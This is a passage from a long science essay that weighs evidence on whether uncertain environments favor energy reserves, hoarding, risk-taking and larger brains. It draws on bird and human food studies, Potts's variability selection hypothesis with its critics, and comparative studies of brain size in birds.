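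The birds with a reliable warning learned what it meant, but they ate less during the warning hour, not more as the researchers had expected. They still lost less weight during the fast, probably because they had already begun to save energy. The birds without a useful warning ate more and were heavier overall, once the analysis allowed for how recently each bird had fasted. That fits the insurance theory, but the researchers had also predicted that these birds would gain weight faster over the 32 days, and they found no evidence of that. With eight birds in each group, the results modestly support an effect of unpredictability itself.

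### Food insecurity and human weight

Nettle and colleagues used the theory to explain why, in rich countries, people who are unsure whether they can afford enough food are often heavier than people who are not. They combined 125 studies and found that the odds of high body weight were about 21 percent higher among food-insecure people. Controlling for income and similar factors made little difference.

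The association differed greatly between groups. Among women in high-income countries, food insecurity raised the odds by about 50 percent. There was no reliable association in men, and none on average in low- and middle-income countries. Within high-income countries, the increase was about 41 percent for adults but only about 11 percent for children. There were also signs that studies without an association were less likely to be published. Correcting for this reduced the overall figure to about 13 percent.

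Nettle and colleagues suggest explanations for some of the gaps. In poorer countries, people may not get enough energy from food to build up fat between shortages. Extra weight may have been more dangerous for men than for women in the past, if men traveled farther and fought more, and in the model a higher cost of weight makes reserves less responsive to the food supply. But in that version of the model, men are also very lean everywhere, whereas men's actual weight has risen as steeply as women's in recent decades. The researchers conclude that food insecurity can be only part of the explanation for obesity.

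*The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, a later survey, complicates the pattern further because it found a higher risk of obesity among severely food-insecure people in an upper-middle-income country, with no significant difference between the sexes. All of this evidence is observational. Bateson and Pepper note that no experiment has yet directly shown that food insecurity makes people gain weight.

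### Hoarding

Hoarding avoids the main drawback of fat, which is that it slows a bird down. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* distinguishes larder hoarding, in which animals such as bees and hamsters defend one central store, from scatter hoarding, in which an animal hides items in many places. A thief that finds one scattered item doesn't get the rest.

Willow tits are scatter hoarders, and one bird weighing 10 to 12 grams may store 50,000 food items or more in a year. Small flocks defend the territory that holds their stores all winter. Related species, such as marsh tits, find hidden food by memory. David Sherry and colleagues covered one eye of each marsh tit with a cap while it hid seeds. Each eye sends its signals to the opposite half of the brain. The birds found their seeds as well as usual when the cap stayed on the same eye, but did no better than random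 searching when the researchers moved it to the other eye.

This kind of memory takes brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. The hippocampus, which is involved in spatial memory, is about twice as large relative to body weight in the most specialized hoarders as in tits that don't hoard. Hoarders can also lose food to thieves. Mountain chickadees prefer to hide food out of sight of nuthatches, which steal it, but don't seem to mind being watched by juncos, which don't steal food.

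Birds that hoard seeds still need body fat, because they can't look for seeds in the dark. *Can optimal caching models predict changes in diurnal feeder use patterns* describes chickadees whose weight rises and falls by more than 10 percent over a day and a night. In models of their daily routine, birds delay much of the weight gain until late in the day, which shortens the time they spend heavy and vulnerable.

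Great tits and blue tits also spend cold winters in northern Europe, but they store no food. They range more widely than the hoarders and eat almost anything. Brodin considers great tits especially good at inventing new ways to feed. In parts of Sweden, they drum on beehives in winter and eat the bees that walk out. Uncertain winters can therefore favor hoarding in one species and a broad diet with inventive feeding in a close relative.

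Predictable change may also explain hoarding better than unpredictable change does. *Seasonal changes in the hippocampal formation of hoarding and non-hoarding tits* found that willow tits hoarded most in September, probably because food is plentiful then. Black-capped chickadees hoard more as the days get shorter. Even in a perfectly regular climate, a bird would benefit from saving some of the autumn surplus for winter. Uncertainty about how hard the winter will be can affect how much to store, but it isn't needed to explain why animals store food.

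### Making conditions steadier

Animals can also reduce the variation that makes a reserve necessary. Haaland and colleagues mention building well-insulated nests and choosing habitats where the food supply varies less. Nest building is a form of niche construction, and hoarding is too, in a broad sense, because hidden seeds make a territory's food supply steadier.

In the 2018 model, reducing the spread of outcomes from 2 to 1 lowers the best safety margin from 0.458 to 0.153 by the published figures. An animal that controls its surroundings may therefore need smaller reserves. But some animals combine control with reserves, such as willow tits, which defend a territory to keep the food they have stored there. Nest building also has drawbacks, such as the time it takes, so there is a limit to how steady an animal should make its surroundings.

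### When a shortfall favors gambling

An animal that is short of food may do better to take a risk. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food by dusk to survive the night. One feeding site always supplies 8 units, and another supplies 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the bird is certain to die if it chooses the steady site and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. If the steady site supplied 12 units and the variable one 8 or 16, the bird should choose the steady one.

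Under the energy budget rule, an animal should avoid risk when it expects to meet its energy needs and accept risk when it does not. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes early experiments by Thomas Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. The juncos preferred a steady supply of seeds when they had plenty of energy and a variable supply with the same average when they were short of energy. A later revision of the theory adds that risk should make little difference when an animal is almost sure to survive or almost sure to starve.

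The logic of the desperate gamble is sound, but the evidence that other animals follow it is much less consistent. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* says that a large literature gives the rule only weak support. Rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* avoided risk when food was easy to reach, but when food took longer to reach they were indifferent to risk rather than drawn to it. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, hungry or thirsty mice became more cautious, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

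Risk-taking can also evolve without desperation. In Haaland and colleagues' 2019 simulations, individuals chose between a safe payoff of 1.8 and a risky one of 0.2 or 3.8, which averages 2. They made this choice one to ten times before reproducing, and their payoffs added up. Even if everyone who took the risk had the same luck, populations whose members chose ten times evolved to take the risk almost every time, because good and bad results largely canceled out within a lifetime. Populations whose members chose only once evolved to play safe. With five choices, the two strategies did about equally well.

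Searching for food involves thousands of small choices, so Haaland and colleagues expect selection to favor whatever gives the highest average payoff. They expect more caution in decisions an animal makes only a few times, such as when to breed or whether to migrate, if bad luck would hit many relatives at once.

### When it pays to act now

Saving resources is worthwhile only if the saver is likely to be able to use them later. The argument that harsh and unpredictable environments favor a focus on the present therefore conflicts with the idea that they favor reserves. Jesse Fenneman and Willem Frankenhuis tested that argument with a mathematical model in *Is impulsive behavior adaptive in harsh and unpredictable environments?* (2020). They defined impulsive behavior as acting without first gathering information about the consequences.

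They found that the answer depends on what "harsh" and "unpredictable" mean. Impulsive choices could be best when something was likely to interrupt the animal before it could use a resource. For example, a bird should eat a berry quickly if a rival may take it while the bird inspects it. Random dangers such as attacks made little difference. Impulsiveness could also be best when resources were generally good or generally bad, but less often when their quality was middling. This is probably because inspecting a berry rarely changes the decision if nearly all berries are good or nearly all are bad.

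*In which environments is impulsive behavior adaptive?* (Fenneman, Frankenhuis and Todd, 2022) compared 30 models from biology, psychology, economics and management. It covered two kinds of impulsiveness, acting without information and preferring sooner rewards over later ones. Both were beneficial when interruptions were common or when an individual was close to a critical threshold, such as bankruptcy. Contrary to the usual claim, both were also beneficial when resources were predictable. Acting without information worked best when the environment never changed or changed very often, and worse in between, where learning is also most useful.

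Impulsiveness can also make up for a mistaken belief. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, simulated agents that chose between a small reward now and a larger one several steps later, which they could lose at any step. The agents believed the probability of getting through each step was 0.99, but it was actually 0.55. Over five steps, they would expect to receive the larger reward 95 percent of the time, when the true figure would be 5 percent. Patient agents chose the delayed reward every time and earned less than impulsive ones. A patient agent with accurate beliefs would have taken the immediate reward whenever it was the better choice, so the result favors impulsiveness only when the world is less certain than an agent thinks.

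Harshness can also discourage experimentation. *Variability and harshness shape flexible strategy-use* sets out a "constrained flexibility framework", in which individuals in unpredictable environments can benefit from trying new strategies if failure isn't too serious. When it is, they do better to stay with a strategy that works.

### Whether accumulation has a limit

Every reserve in these models has an upper limit, which depends on how much harm comes from holding it. In the example of the winter bird, suppose each unit of fat lowered survival by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. The bird would then do better to store enough for the rare 40-unit night, because 40 units would give it a 96 percent chance of survival and 8 would give it 89 percent. A 41st unit would still lower survival without any benefit, since no night requires more than 40.

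Real shortages may have no clear maximum. Suppose half of all nights require more than 10 units, a quarter more than 20, an eighth more than 30, and so on. If each stored unit lowers survival by 1 percentage point, the best store is about 26 units. If the reduction is a tenth as large, the best store is about 60 units, and if it is a hundredth as large, about 94. Making the reduction ten times smaller adds only about 34 units because larger stores protect against ever rarer nights. The best store would grow without limit only if storage did not lower survival at all. It could be much larger if extreme shortages were more common.

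Hoarded food burdens an animal less than fat does, which may be why a willow tit can store tens of thousands of items but can't carry much extra weight. Even so, a hoarder has to find and hide each item, remember where it is and keep thieves away.

For Premise 2, the biology therefore supports the idea that uncertainty can favor reserves, but not that it generally favors ever larger ones. In these models, stores only protect against shortage. An animal might have reason to keep accumulating if a larger store also helped it defeat rivals, but that reason would also apply in a perfectly predictable world.

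## Variability selection and human intelligence

Rick Potts's variability selection hypothesis is the main support from human evolution for Premise 1. Potts originally thought that the spread of dry grassland had driven human evolution. He held that view in the mid-1980s, when he was working at Olorgesailie, a basin in southern Kenya whose sediments cover about a million years. But he recalls in *Climate and human evolution* that the sediments showed a large lake coming and going several times, with a volcanic eruption and a severe drought in between, rather than steady drying.

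The animal fossils also raised a problem, because the specialized grazers that dominated the savanna died out about half a million years ago, while smaller relatives with more varied diets survived. For example, the giant baboon *Theropithecus* ate grass, while the living baboon *Papio* eats almost anything. Potts wondered whether something similar had happened to hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line).

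### What Potts proposed

Potts published the variability selection hypothesis in 1996 and described it at length in 1998 in *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution*. The hypothesis is that some adaptations evolved because of "large environmentally caused inconsistencies in selective conditions". Over hundreds of thousands of years, one lineage might live through wet woodland, dry grassland and woodland again. Genes that suit only one habitat spread while it lasts and become rarer when it disappears. Genes that help their carriers cope with many habitats may never be the best at any one time, but they persist, and over many such changes they can accumulate and produce complex abilities.

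Potts says that variability selection can prepare organisms for settings their ancestors never met, because they have adapted to change itself. Potts (1999), in *Variability selection in hominid evolution*, describes walking upright, larger brains and complex social life as successive steps toward this adaptability.

As in bet-hedging, a versatile type can do worse than a specialist for a long time and still win in the end. Potts has suggested that unstable conditions can increase genetic variety within a population, plasticity in how individuals develop, and versatility in how they behave. Genetic variety can save a lineage without making any individual more flexible, so the argument about human intelligence depends on plasticity and versatility.

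Potts also disputes the view of some evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists mostly of special-purpose mechanisms for problems that recurred throughout the Pleistocene, the epoch that began about 2.6 million years ago. He argues that the environment was too inconsistent to produce such a mind. He may be right about habitats, but learning still needs some regularity within each lifetime.

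### Four accounts of the climate

Several other hypotheses also give climate a central role in human evolution, but they emphasize different features of it.

| Hypothesis | What mattered | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Savanna | Dry, open grassland, or a steady trend toward it | Hominins living mainly in open country, or moving into it over time |
| Seasonality | Wet and dry or warm and cold seasons within each lifetime | Traits suited to a repeated yearly pattern |
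| Variability selection | Large changes of habitat over many generations | Hominins persisting through many habitats, and new abilities appearing when fluctuation was greatest |
| Pulsed climate variability | Short episodes of extreme wet and dry, separated by long calmer periods | New species, larger brains and migrations clustered in those episodes |

The savanna hypothesis relies on directional selection, in which the same traits stay useful. Potts objects that the earliest upright walkers lived in forest, woodland and grassland. He also cites the ratio of heavy to light oxygen in the shells of tiny sea creatures, which reflects ocean temperature and the amount of ice on land. Over the past 700,000 years, single swings in this ratio have exceeded the total change in its average over the past 6 million years.

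Potts acknowledges that a changing climate does not prove that hominins faced changing conditions. A species can follow its preferred habitat as it moves, and most do. His hypothesis therefore needs evidence that hominins stayed in place and adjusted to the changes there.

At Combe Grenal, a cave in France, Neanderthals left stone tools in layers from both warm and glacial periods between about 140,000 and 50,000 years ago. As the climate grew colder, they switched from hunting mainly red deer to hunting reindeer. That change fits the variability selection hypothesis, but it was slow, and Neanderthals' bodies were specifically adapted to cold. Potts accepts that human evolution included both adaptation to variability and adaptation to specific conditions.

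*A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* (Maslin, Shultz and Trauth, 2015) presents the pulsed climate variability framework, in which short episodes of extreme change interrupted East Africa's long drying trend every 400,000 or 800,000 years. In each episode, lakes filled much of the Rift Valley and vanished four or five times. One of these episodes, about 1.9 million years ago, coincided with the appearance of *Homo erectus*, whose brain was more than 80 percent larger than that of the much earlier *Australopithecus afarensis*.

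Maslin and colleagues argue that variability selection does not easily explain why new species and migrations came in bursts, because it emphasizes a long trend toward a drier and more variable climate. They also allow for several causes within one episode. Drought might favor some traits, competition around full lakes might favor others, and either extreme might isolate populations until they became separate species. Their framework applies only until about 800,000 years ago, when the growth and retreat of ice sheets began to complicate the tropical climate, so it does not cover the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

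### When such selection could work

Potts first stated his idea without a mathematical model. The archaeologist Matt Grove later supplied one, which followed a single gene in a fluctuating environment (Grove 2011). One version of the gene made its carriers versatile, and it had to invade a population with two other versions, each suited to one extreme. The environment first followed a smooth, regular wave and then a record of real climate over the past 5 million years. Under the regular wave, generalist versions of the gene took over completely.

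In the model, fluctuation can favor broad tolerance, even when the fluctuation is perfectly regular. But a gene for tolerating two climates is far simpler than anything that could produce human intelligence.

The speed of change also matters. Suppose wet and dry phases each last 10,000 years, or 400 generations of 25 years. A specialist has a fitness of 1 in its own phase and 0.9 in the other, for a geometric mean of about 0.95. A versatile type with a constant fitness of 0.99 should therefore win in the long run. If it starts a wet phase as common as the wet specialist, it falls to just under 2 percent of the population by the end, which is enough to recover when the climate changes.

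A versatile type with a fitness of 0.97 also has a higher geometric mean than the specialists. But after 400 generations it would make up only about 5 in a million individuals, so it would almost certainly vanish from a population of 10,000 before the dry phase began. Slow climate cycles can favor versatility only if it lowers fitness very slightly, or if mutation or migration keeps reintroducing it.

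Botero and colleagues' simulations raise a similar difficulty. Adaptive tracking prevailed in them when cues were poor and a cycle lasted about 1,000 generations. The main wet-dry cycle in tropical Africa is nearly that long, at about 20,000 years, or 800 human generations.

Supporters of Potts's hypothesis can answer that local conditions changed much faster than this cycle. According to Maslin and colleagues, the Rift Valley lakes may have appeared within a few hundred years, and they grew and shrank erratically for up to 2,000 years before disappearing. The hypothesis is more plausible for changes on that scale, though researchers have mostly tested it against full cycles of 20,000 years or longer.

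### Matching the climate to the fossils

*Climatic fluctuations drove key events in human evolution* (2011) describes another of Grove's studies, which used genetic modeling to reconstruct how human ancestors probably responded to climate over 5 million years. Periods of rapid temperature fluctuation coincided with key events, including the appearance and spread of stone tools. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often such coincidences would happen by chance.

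Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, tried to calculate when the climate was highly variable, starting from the earth's orbit instead of the fossils. The direction of the earth's axis slowly rotates, which strengthens and weakens the African monsoon over cycles of roughly 20,000 years. These swings are larger when the orbit is more elongated. They used the shape of the orbit to predict 32 stages of high variability over the past 5 million years.

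The prediction was checked against two seabed records. The variability of windblown dust in the Arabian Sea rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 transitions between stages. The variability of dark layers in the Mediterranean, which form when heavy African rains swell the Nile, did so at 37 of 59. The orbital model therefore seems a reasonable guide to the region's climate, especially as recorded in the dust.

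Potts and Faith then counted how many events in human evolution overlapped with the eight longest stages, each lasting more than 192,000 years. These stages cover about 43 percent of the period, so many events would fall in them by chance. To allow for this, the researchers scattered the events at random 5,000 times and counted the matches.

| Events | Overlapping a long variable stage | Chance of at least as many matches at random |
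|---|---|---|
| First appearances of hominin species | 8 of 9 | 2.4% |
| Last appearances of hominin species | 4 of 7 | 69% |
| New kinds of stone tools and migrations | 6 of 7 | 4.1% |

New species and new behavior appeared in the variable stages more often than chance would predict, while extinctions did not. But the result depends on very few events. If each event has a fixed chance of falling in a variable stage, the published figures imply that this chance is about one half for first appearances. Seven out of nine first appearances would then fall in variable stages at random about 11 percent of the time, and five out of seven events for tools and migrations would do so about 17 percent of the time. Moving one event in either group would therefore remove its statistical significance.

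Two of the most important matches fall close to the start of their stages. The oldest African *Homo erectus* fossils are 1.90 to 1.88 million years old, and the stage they match began 1.888 million years ago. The oldest *Homo* fossils are 2.80 to 2.75 million years old, and their stage began 2.795 million years ago. Both were present almost as soon as the long period of instability began, which left little time for that instability to produce them. Both probably existed before their oldest known fossils, so they may have evolved in calmer conditions.

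Potts and Faith answer doubts about dating by arguing that errors in the dates should be random with respect to climate, so they should not create a false match. They also argue that the stages are long enough to allow for a delay between a cause and its appearance in the fossil record. This second argument works for an event late in a stage, but not for one at its beginning.

They also checked whether more fossils survive from the variable stages. At Hadar in Ethiopia, only 24 of 114 *A. afarensis* specimens come from the long variable stage, although it covers slightly more than half of the time recorded there. At Olorgesailie, only 5 of 29 levels with archaeological remains come from a long variable stage. These checks make a preservation bias unlikely, but they can't remove the effects of choices made in the analysis, such as using 8 of the 32 variable stages, leaving out several poorly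 dated species, or counting *Homo habilis* and *Homo rudolfensis*, which appeared at nearly the same time, as two independent events.

The spread of early *Homo* into Asia also supports the hypothesis. At Nihewan in northern China, toolmakers lived through changes from mostly dry grassland to almost complete woodland between 1.66 and 1.36 million years ago. Others reached tropical Java at about the same time. A species that could live only in African grassland would not have managed this. The evidence shows that these hominins were adaptable but reveals less about how they became so.

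Potts and Faith also cite, as a case of success in a variable environment, an experiment in which less fit bacteria eventually won because they had more potential to adapt further. But the bacteria came from the long-running *E. coli* experiment, in which conditions stayed constant. The result shows that a lineage can win later despite being less fit now, but it doesn't show that variability favors such lineages.

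### Olorgesailie in more detail

Later work at Olorgesailie compared climate and behavior in one region instead of across a continent. In 2018 Alison Brooks, Potts and colleagues reported that people there were making Middle Stone Age tools by about 320,000 years ago. Earlier inhabitants had made large hand axes, mostly from local stone. The new tools were smaller and more carefully planned, and included points that people may have attached to shafts. The toolmakers also processed red pigment and obtained obsidian, a volcanic glass that makes very sharp edges, from 25 to 50 kilometers away or farther.

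About 85 percent of the large mammal species in the older deposits had also disappeared by then. But erosion had removed the local sediments from the period when the change took place, between about 500,000 and 320,000 years ago.

Potts and colleagues drilled a 139-meter core in a neighboring basin, about 24 kilometers from the archaeological sites, to learn what the environment had been like during the gap. They reported in 2020 that fresh water and grassland had been fairly dependable until about 400,000 years ago. Movements of the earth's crust then broke the landscape into smaller basins, and water supplies, grassland and tree cover fluctuated more and more. Potts and colleagues suggest that the new tools and social habits succeeded because they helped people manage these less reliable resources.

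The order of events fits the hypothesis, but the core fills the gap only in the environmental record. The new tools could have appeared at any time between about 500,000 and 320,000 years ago, so people may have invented them before resources became less reliable. The change could also have been cultural, with people learning new techniques from one another, rather than a result of natural selection for more adaptable brains. Geological faulting also caused part of the instability, so the site is not a straightforward test of climate's effect.

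### Sharing instead of hoarding

The obsidian is especially relevant to Premise 2. Brooks and colleagues think the distances point to contact and exchange between groups, although people could have walked to the sources themselves. Ties between groups would have been valuable when local supplies failed.

For example, suppose two groups each need 10 units of food in a season. Each finds 15 in a good season and 5 in a bad one, and a quarter of seasons are bad. Alone, each group runs short 25 percent of the time. If their bad seasons are independent and they share all their food equally, they run short only when both have a bad season, about 6 percent of the time. If droughts always hit both groups together, sharing doesn't reduce the risk, which gives people a reason to keep ties with distant groups.

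Neither group has stored anything. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner described a real system of this kind among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who exchange gifts with partners in other areas and can go to stay with them when times are hard. People in such a system depend on others' willingness to help, which they might lose by hoarding. So in one of the best-known cases of human adaptation to unpredictable resources, the proposed response was to spread risk across groups rather than accumulate reserves.

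Potts argued in 1998 that cooperation within groups would be a good way to cope with unexpected ecological change. Masaaki Inaba and Eizo Akiyama of the University of Tsukuba explored a similar idea on a larger scale in a 2025 simulation study, in which environmental variability promoted cooperation among groups spread across a landscape. The study shows that variability can have this effect under the model's assumptions, but not that it did in Africa.

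### African mammals as a test

If variability drove evolution in hominins, it might have done so in other mammals too, and many of them left far more fossils than hominins did. Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*, tested this idea on large plant-eaters such as antelopes, pigs and elephants. They combined 31 environmental records, including pollen, dust and lake sediments, from 17 places in and around Africa, and measured how widely each varied within successive periods.

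Cohen and colleagues then estimated how often species arose and died out in eastern Africa over the past 3.75 million years. They used a method that wildlife biologists use to estimate populations from repeated captures of marked animals. If a species appears in one period, is missing from the next and then reappears, it must have existed throughout. The researchers used such gaps to estimate how incomplete the fossil record is at different times and correct for it, whereas earlier studies had often treated a species' first and last known fossils as its true beginning and end.

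African environments became steadily more variable from about 3.7 million years ago, with a cycle of about 400,000 years on top of the trend. This pattern agrees fairly well with Potts and Faith's account of the climate. But the rates at which species arose and died out showed no matching trend. Across 30 comparisons with different measures of variability, the average correlation was −0.09, and none was statistically significant. A separate analysis of the Turkana Basin in Kenya and Ethiopia also found no relationship.

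Cohen says in a university report on the study that there is "no reason to think" climate would affect only hominins (Stolte 2022, *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought*). He wants researchers to stop accepting the hypothesis as a basic principle for reading the fossil record, but he does not conclude that variability was unimportant for human evolution.

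The study is better at ruling out a strong, continent-wide effect than a smaller one. The eastern African comparison had only 14 data points, so a correlation would usually have to exceed about 0.52 to be statistically significant. The study also had to group the fossil data into 250,000-year periods, which are too long to capture a 400,000-year cycle properly because one period can include parts of both a variable stage and a calm one. The test could therefore easily have missed the pattern that Potts and Faith reported. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and say that faster fluctuations could still have mattered.

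Potts's defenders can also answer that his original hypothesis explained how some lineages become versatile and did not predict faster turnover of species. A versatile lineage might survive instability without splitting or dying out. Potts and Faith later connected variability to the origin and extinction of species, because broken-up habitats can isolate populations. Cohen and colleagues' results count mainly against this broader version. The original version is harder to refute, but it makes fewer predictions that the fossil record can test.

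### New places or changing places

In 2022, the climate scientist Axel Timmermann and colleagues simulated 2 million years of global climate and combined the results with thousands of fossils and archaeological finds to estimate where different human species could have lived. Slow changes in the earth's orbit strongly affected these habitats by altering temperature, rainfall and plant growth.

People could present the study as support for variability selection because it gave climate change a large role in human evolution and found that later humans coped with a much wider range of conditions. It also suggested that climate disruptions contributed to the emergence of *Homo sapiens* in southern Africa between about 400,000 and 300,000 years ago.

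But the study also found that early *Homo* lived mainly where orbital changes had little effect on the climate. Timmermann has argued that early *Homo sapiens*, too, often moved into habitats that were new to them but stable. If so, people became versatile by spreading into different places rather than by staying in one place as it changed. A 2023 study by Elke Zeller, Timmermann and colleagues supports the idea that variety across space mattered. It found that humans preferred areas where several types of vegetation lay close together.

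Potts's side can reasonably answer that a population must already be adaptable to succeed in a new habitat, and that earlier instability could have made it so. The finding about early *Homo* is harder to accommodate, since Potts and Faith place the first migrations out of Africa in a long period of high variability. Some of the disagreement may come from scale, because a global climate simulation can miss the loss of a single lake, which could matter a great deal to the people living beside it.

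### Other explanations of human intelligence

Some of the main rival explanations of human intelligence do not require an unstable climate. According to the social brain hypothesis, larger brains evolved because they helped individuals manage relationships, gain influence and hold groups together. As each generation became better at this, its members faced cleverer rivals and allies, so selection could continue even if the climate never changed. Under the related Red Queen hypothesis, species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

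The fossil record does not clearly separate these explanations from variability selection. Several hominin species lived near Lake Turkana between about 1.9 and 1.8 million years ago. Potts and Faith place most of this time in a long stage of variable climate. Maslin and colleagues point out that the lake was then at its largest and food was probably plentiful, which could have made competition between species more important than the climate.

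Potts sees social and ecological explanations as compatible. He argues that when resources move or become uncertain, individuals have to compete and cooperate in new ways. That is plausible, but if climate can act through social life, evidence for social causes no longer counts against his hypothesis, and it becomes harder to say what evidence would.

Any account of larger brains also has to explain how hominins could support them. A big brain needs a lot of energy and takes a long time to grow, so the expensive brain framework emphasizes better food, protection from predators and help with raising children. An unstable climate could make intelligence more useful without providing any of these.

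Culture may explain much of humans' later flexibility. In 2025 Emily Hallett and colleagues reported that people in Africa began using a substantially wider range of habitats about 70,000 years ago, including more forests and deserts. *Homo sapiens* had existed for more than 200,000 years by then, and brains were already about as large as they are today. People may have expanded into these habitats because they had accumulated knowledge and wider social networks, without their intelligence evolving any further.

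The hardest problem for variability selection is that human intelligence evolved only once, while many species experienced the same climate. *Paranthropus boisei*, a hominin with huge teeth and a specialized way of life, survived in East Africa for about a million years, including long periods of variable climate. Potts counted hominin fossils from Koobi Fora, on the eastern side of Lake Turkana, and found that *Homo* made up 75 percent of them in one variable period and only 43 percent in the calmer one that followed. In the next two periods, though, its share was 67 and then 61 percent, a difference too small to mean much with so few fossils.

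The variability selection hypothesis was inspired by the baboons, pigs and elephants that replaced the specialized grazers at Olorgesailie. These animals had broader diets or used more kinds of habitat than the grazers, but none of them evolved anything like human intelligence.

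## Do variable habitats go with larger brains in other animals?

Human evolution is a single case, so it can't show by itself whether variable conditions generally favor intelligence. But many lineages of birds and mammals have independently encountered variable habitats. If such conditions do generally favor intelligence, large brains should have evolved repeatedly in those habitats.

Most of this research tests the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved because they help animals survive change by altering their behavior. For example, when snow covers its usual food, a bird might remember another feeding site or work out how to open an unfamiliar seed.

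Larger animals have larger brains, so researchers compare each species' brain with the size expected for its body. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, used data on 2,062 species and found that brain mass rises roughly with body mass to the power of 0.59. A bird twice as heavy as another should have a brain about 1.5 times as heavy, and a species whose brain is heavier than expected has a large relative brain size. The calculation also allows for shared ancestry, because related species that may all have inherited a large brain from one ancestor don't count as separate cases.

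Relative brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. Birds with relatively large brains invent more new ways of feeding. But *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) cites a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control and relative brain size did not strongly predict it. In mammals, brain mass also doesn't follow a simple power of body mass, so calculations that assume it does can give the wrong relative brain size for a species.

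### Animals released in new places

People have released many species outside their native ranges, where some established themselves and others died out. In 2005, Sol, Duncan and colleagues analyzed more than 600 such introductions of birds and found that species with larger brains relative to their body size tended to establish themselves more successfully (*Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment*). Sol, Bacher and colleagues later found the same in more than 400 introductions of mammals (*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*).

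*Smart Moves* reports the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions. But in Australasia, species with smaller brains did better, possibly because resources there were too scarce to support a large brain.

These results suggest that large brains help animals cope with unfamiliar places, but an unfamiliar place may have a steady climate. The advantage also doesn't extend to every new setting. For *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*, Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015) recorded the birds at 93 sites in Oslo and 188 forest and farmland sites around the city. Brain size did not predict which species lived in the city. Species that were common nearby were also common in Oslo, perhaps because they had more chances to move in.

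### Birds in variable habitats

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the skulls of 4,744 birds from 1,217 species and used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied across each species' range. Among birds that stayed in one region all year, those in more variable places had larger brains relative to their body size.

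Most of the variation in brain size reflected body size, and environmental variation accounted for only about 4 percent overall. It accounted for much more within some groups, including 19 percent among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44 percent among owls. The group that includes grouse and pheasants did not follow the pattern.

Most of the environmental differences fell along a single scale that combined strong seasons, long snow cover and large differences between years. A correlation between brain size and that scale can't separate the effects of predictable and unpredictable variation. But Sayol and colleagues also found larger brains in birds whose habitats scored higher on a second scale, which was almost unrelated to the seasons and mainly reflected irregular events in warmer regions, such as occasional droughts. This is better evidence that irregular variation matters, although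 the birds may have been able to predict some of it from cues.

Other features of a species' life may matter more. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species and found that how birds forage and how developed their chicks are at hatching have clear effects on brain size.

Fristoe and colleagues tested whether large brains buffer populations against change. They used annual counts of 126 North American species to estimate how much each population fluctuated from year to year, after allowing for long-term trends and differences between observers. Small-brained species had less stable populations in more variable environments, while the populations of large-brained species were about equally stable across environments.

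Populations can also fluctuate because of crowding. Fristoe and colleagues could check for this only in the 27 species without long-term trends. The buffering effect was statistically significant with one reconstruction of the birds' family tree (p = 0.04), but only marginal on average across 1,000 possible trees (p = 0.06). The evidence for buffering is therefore good but not conclusive.

### Which came first

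Even if large brains help birds in variable habitats, the habitats may not have caused the brains to evolve. Suppose 100 lineages live in stable forests and 20 of them have large brains. Ten of the large-brained lineages and eight of the small-brained ones then move to places with harsh winters. Large-brained lineages now make up 56 percent of those in the variable habitat and 12 percent of those in the stable one, even though no lineage's brain size has changed.

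To distinguish these histories, Fristoe and colleagues classified 1,288 non-migratory bird species as large- or small-brained and as living in stable or variable habitats. They then used the birds' family tree to estimate how often lineages had switched between categories. If variability drives the evolution of large brains, small-brained lineages should have become large-brained more often in variable habitats. If large brains help birds colonize variable habitats, large-brained lineages should have moved into them from stable habitats more often than small-brained ones.

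The results supported colonization, since large-brained lineages entered variable habitats more readily under most definitions of "large" and "variable". Large brains were generally no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, and under one set of definitions there was weak evidence that they evolved more often in stable habitats. Parrots, bowerbirds and hornbills all evolved large brains with no apparent history of living in especially variable climates.

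This method infers the past from living species, and it has several weaknesses. The analysis divides brain size and variability into two categories each, although both are continuous. Failing to detect a difference between the rates also doesn't prove that they were equal. A lineage that stayed in one place while its climate became unstable would look like one that had moved to a variable habitat, so "colonization" here includes surviving a change in the habitat a lineage already occupied. Climate is also only one source of variability. Parrots and hornbills often have to find fruit that ripens at different times in different places, even where the weather is steady.

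Sayol and colleagues compared a model in which brain size drifted at random with models in which selection pulled it toward an optimum that could differ between regions. In the best-fitting model, the optimum was higher for birds living outside the tropics all year. This fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis, but they acknowledge that the birds' ancestors may already have had large brains when they arrived. Even then, they argue, selection must have favored keeping an organ that uses so much energy. If so, variable habitats could maintain large brains that first evolved elsewhere.

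Island birds provide the strongest evidence for a link between unpredictable habitats and larger brains. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of animal behavior on islands, describes a comparison of more than 1,900 bird species in which island species had larger brains. The researchers attributed the difference to natural selection under the islands' unpredictable year-to-year conditions. In a separate comparison of 40 species of crows and ravens, brain size did not predict which ones colonized islands, which counts against the explanation that large-brained birds are simply better at getting there. So unpredictability may enlarge brains in some settings, even if it doesn't explain most of the major increases in brain size among birds.

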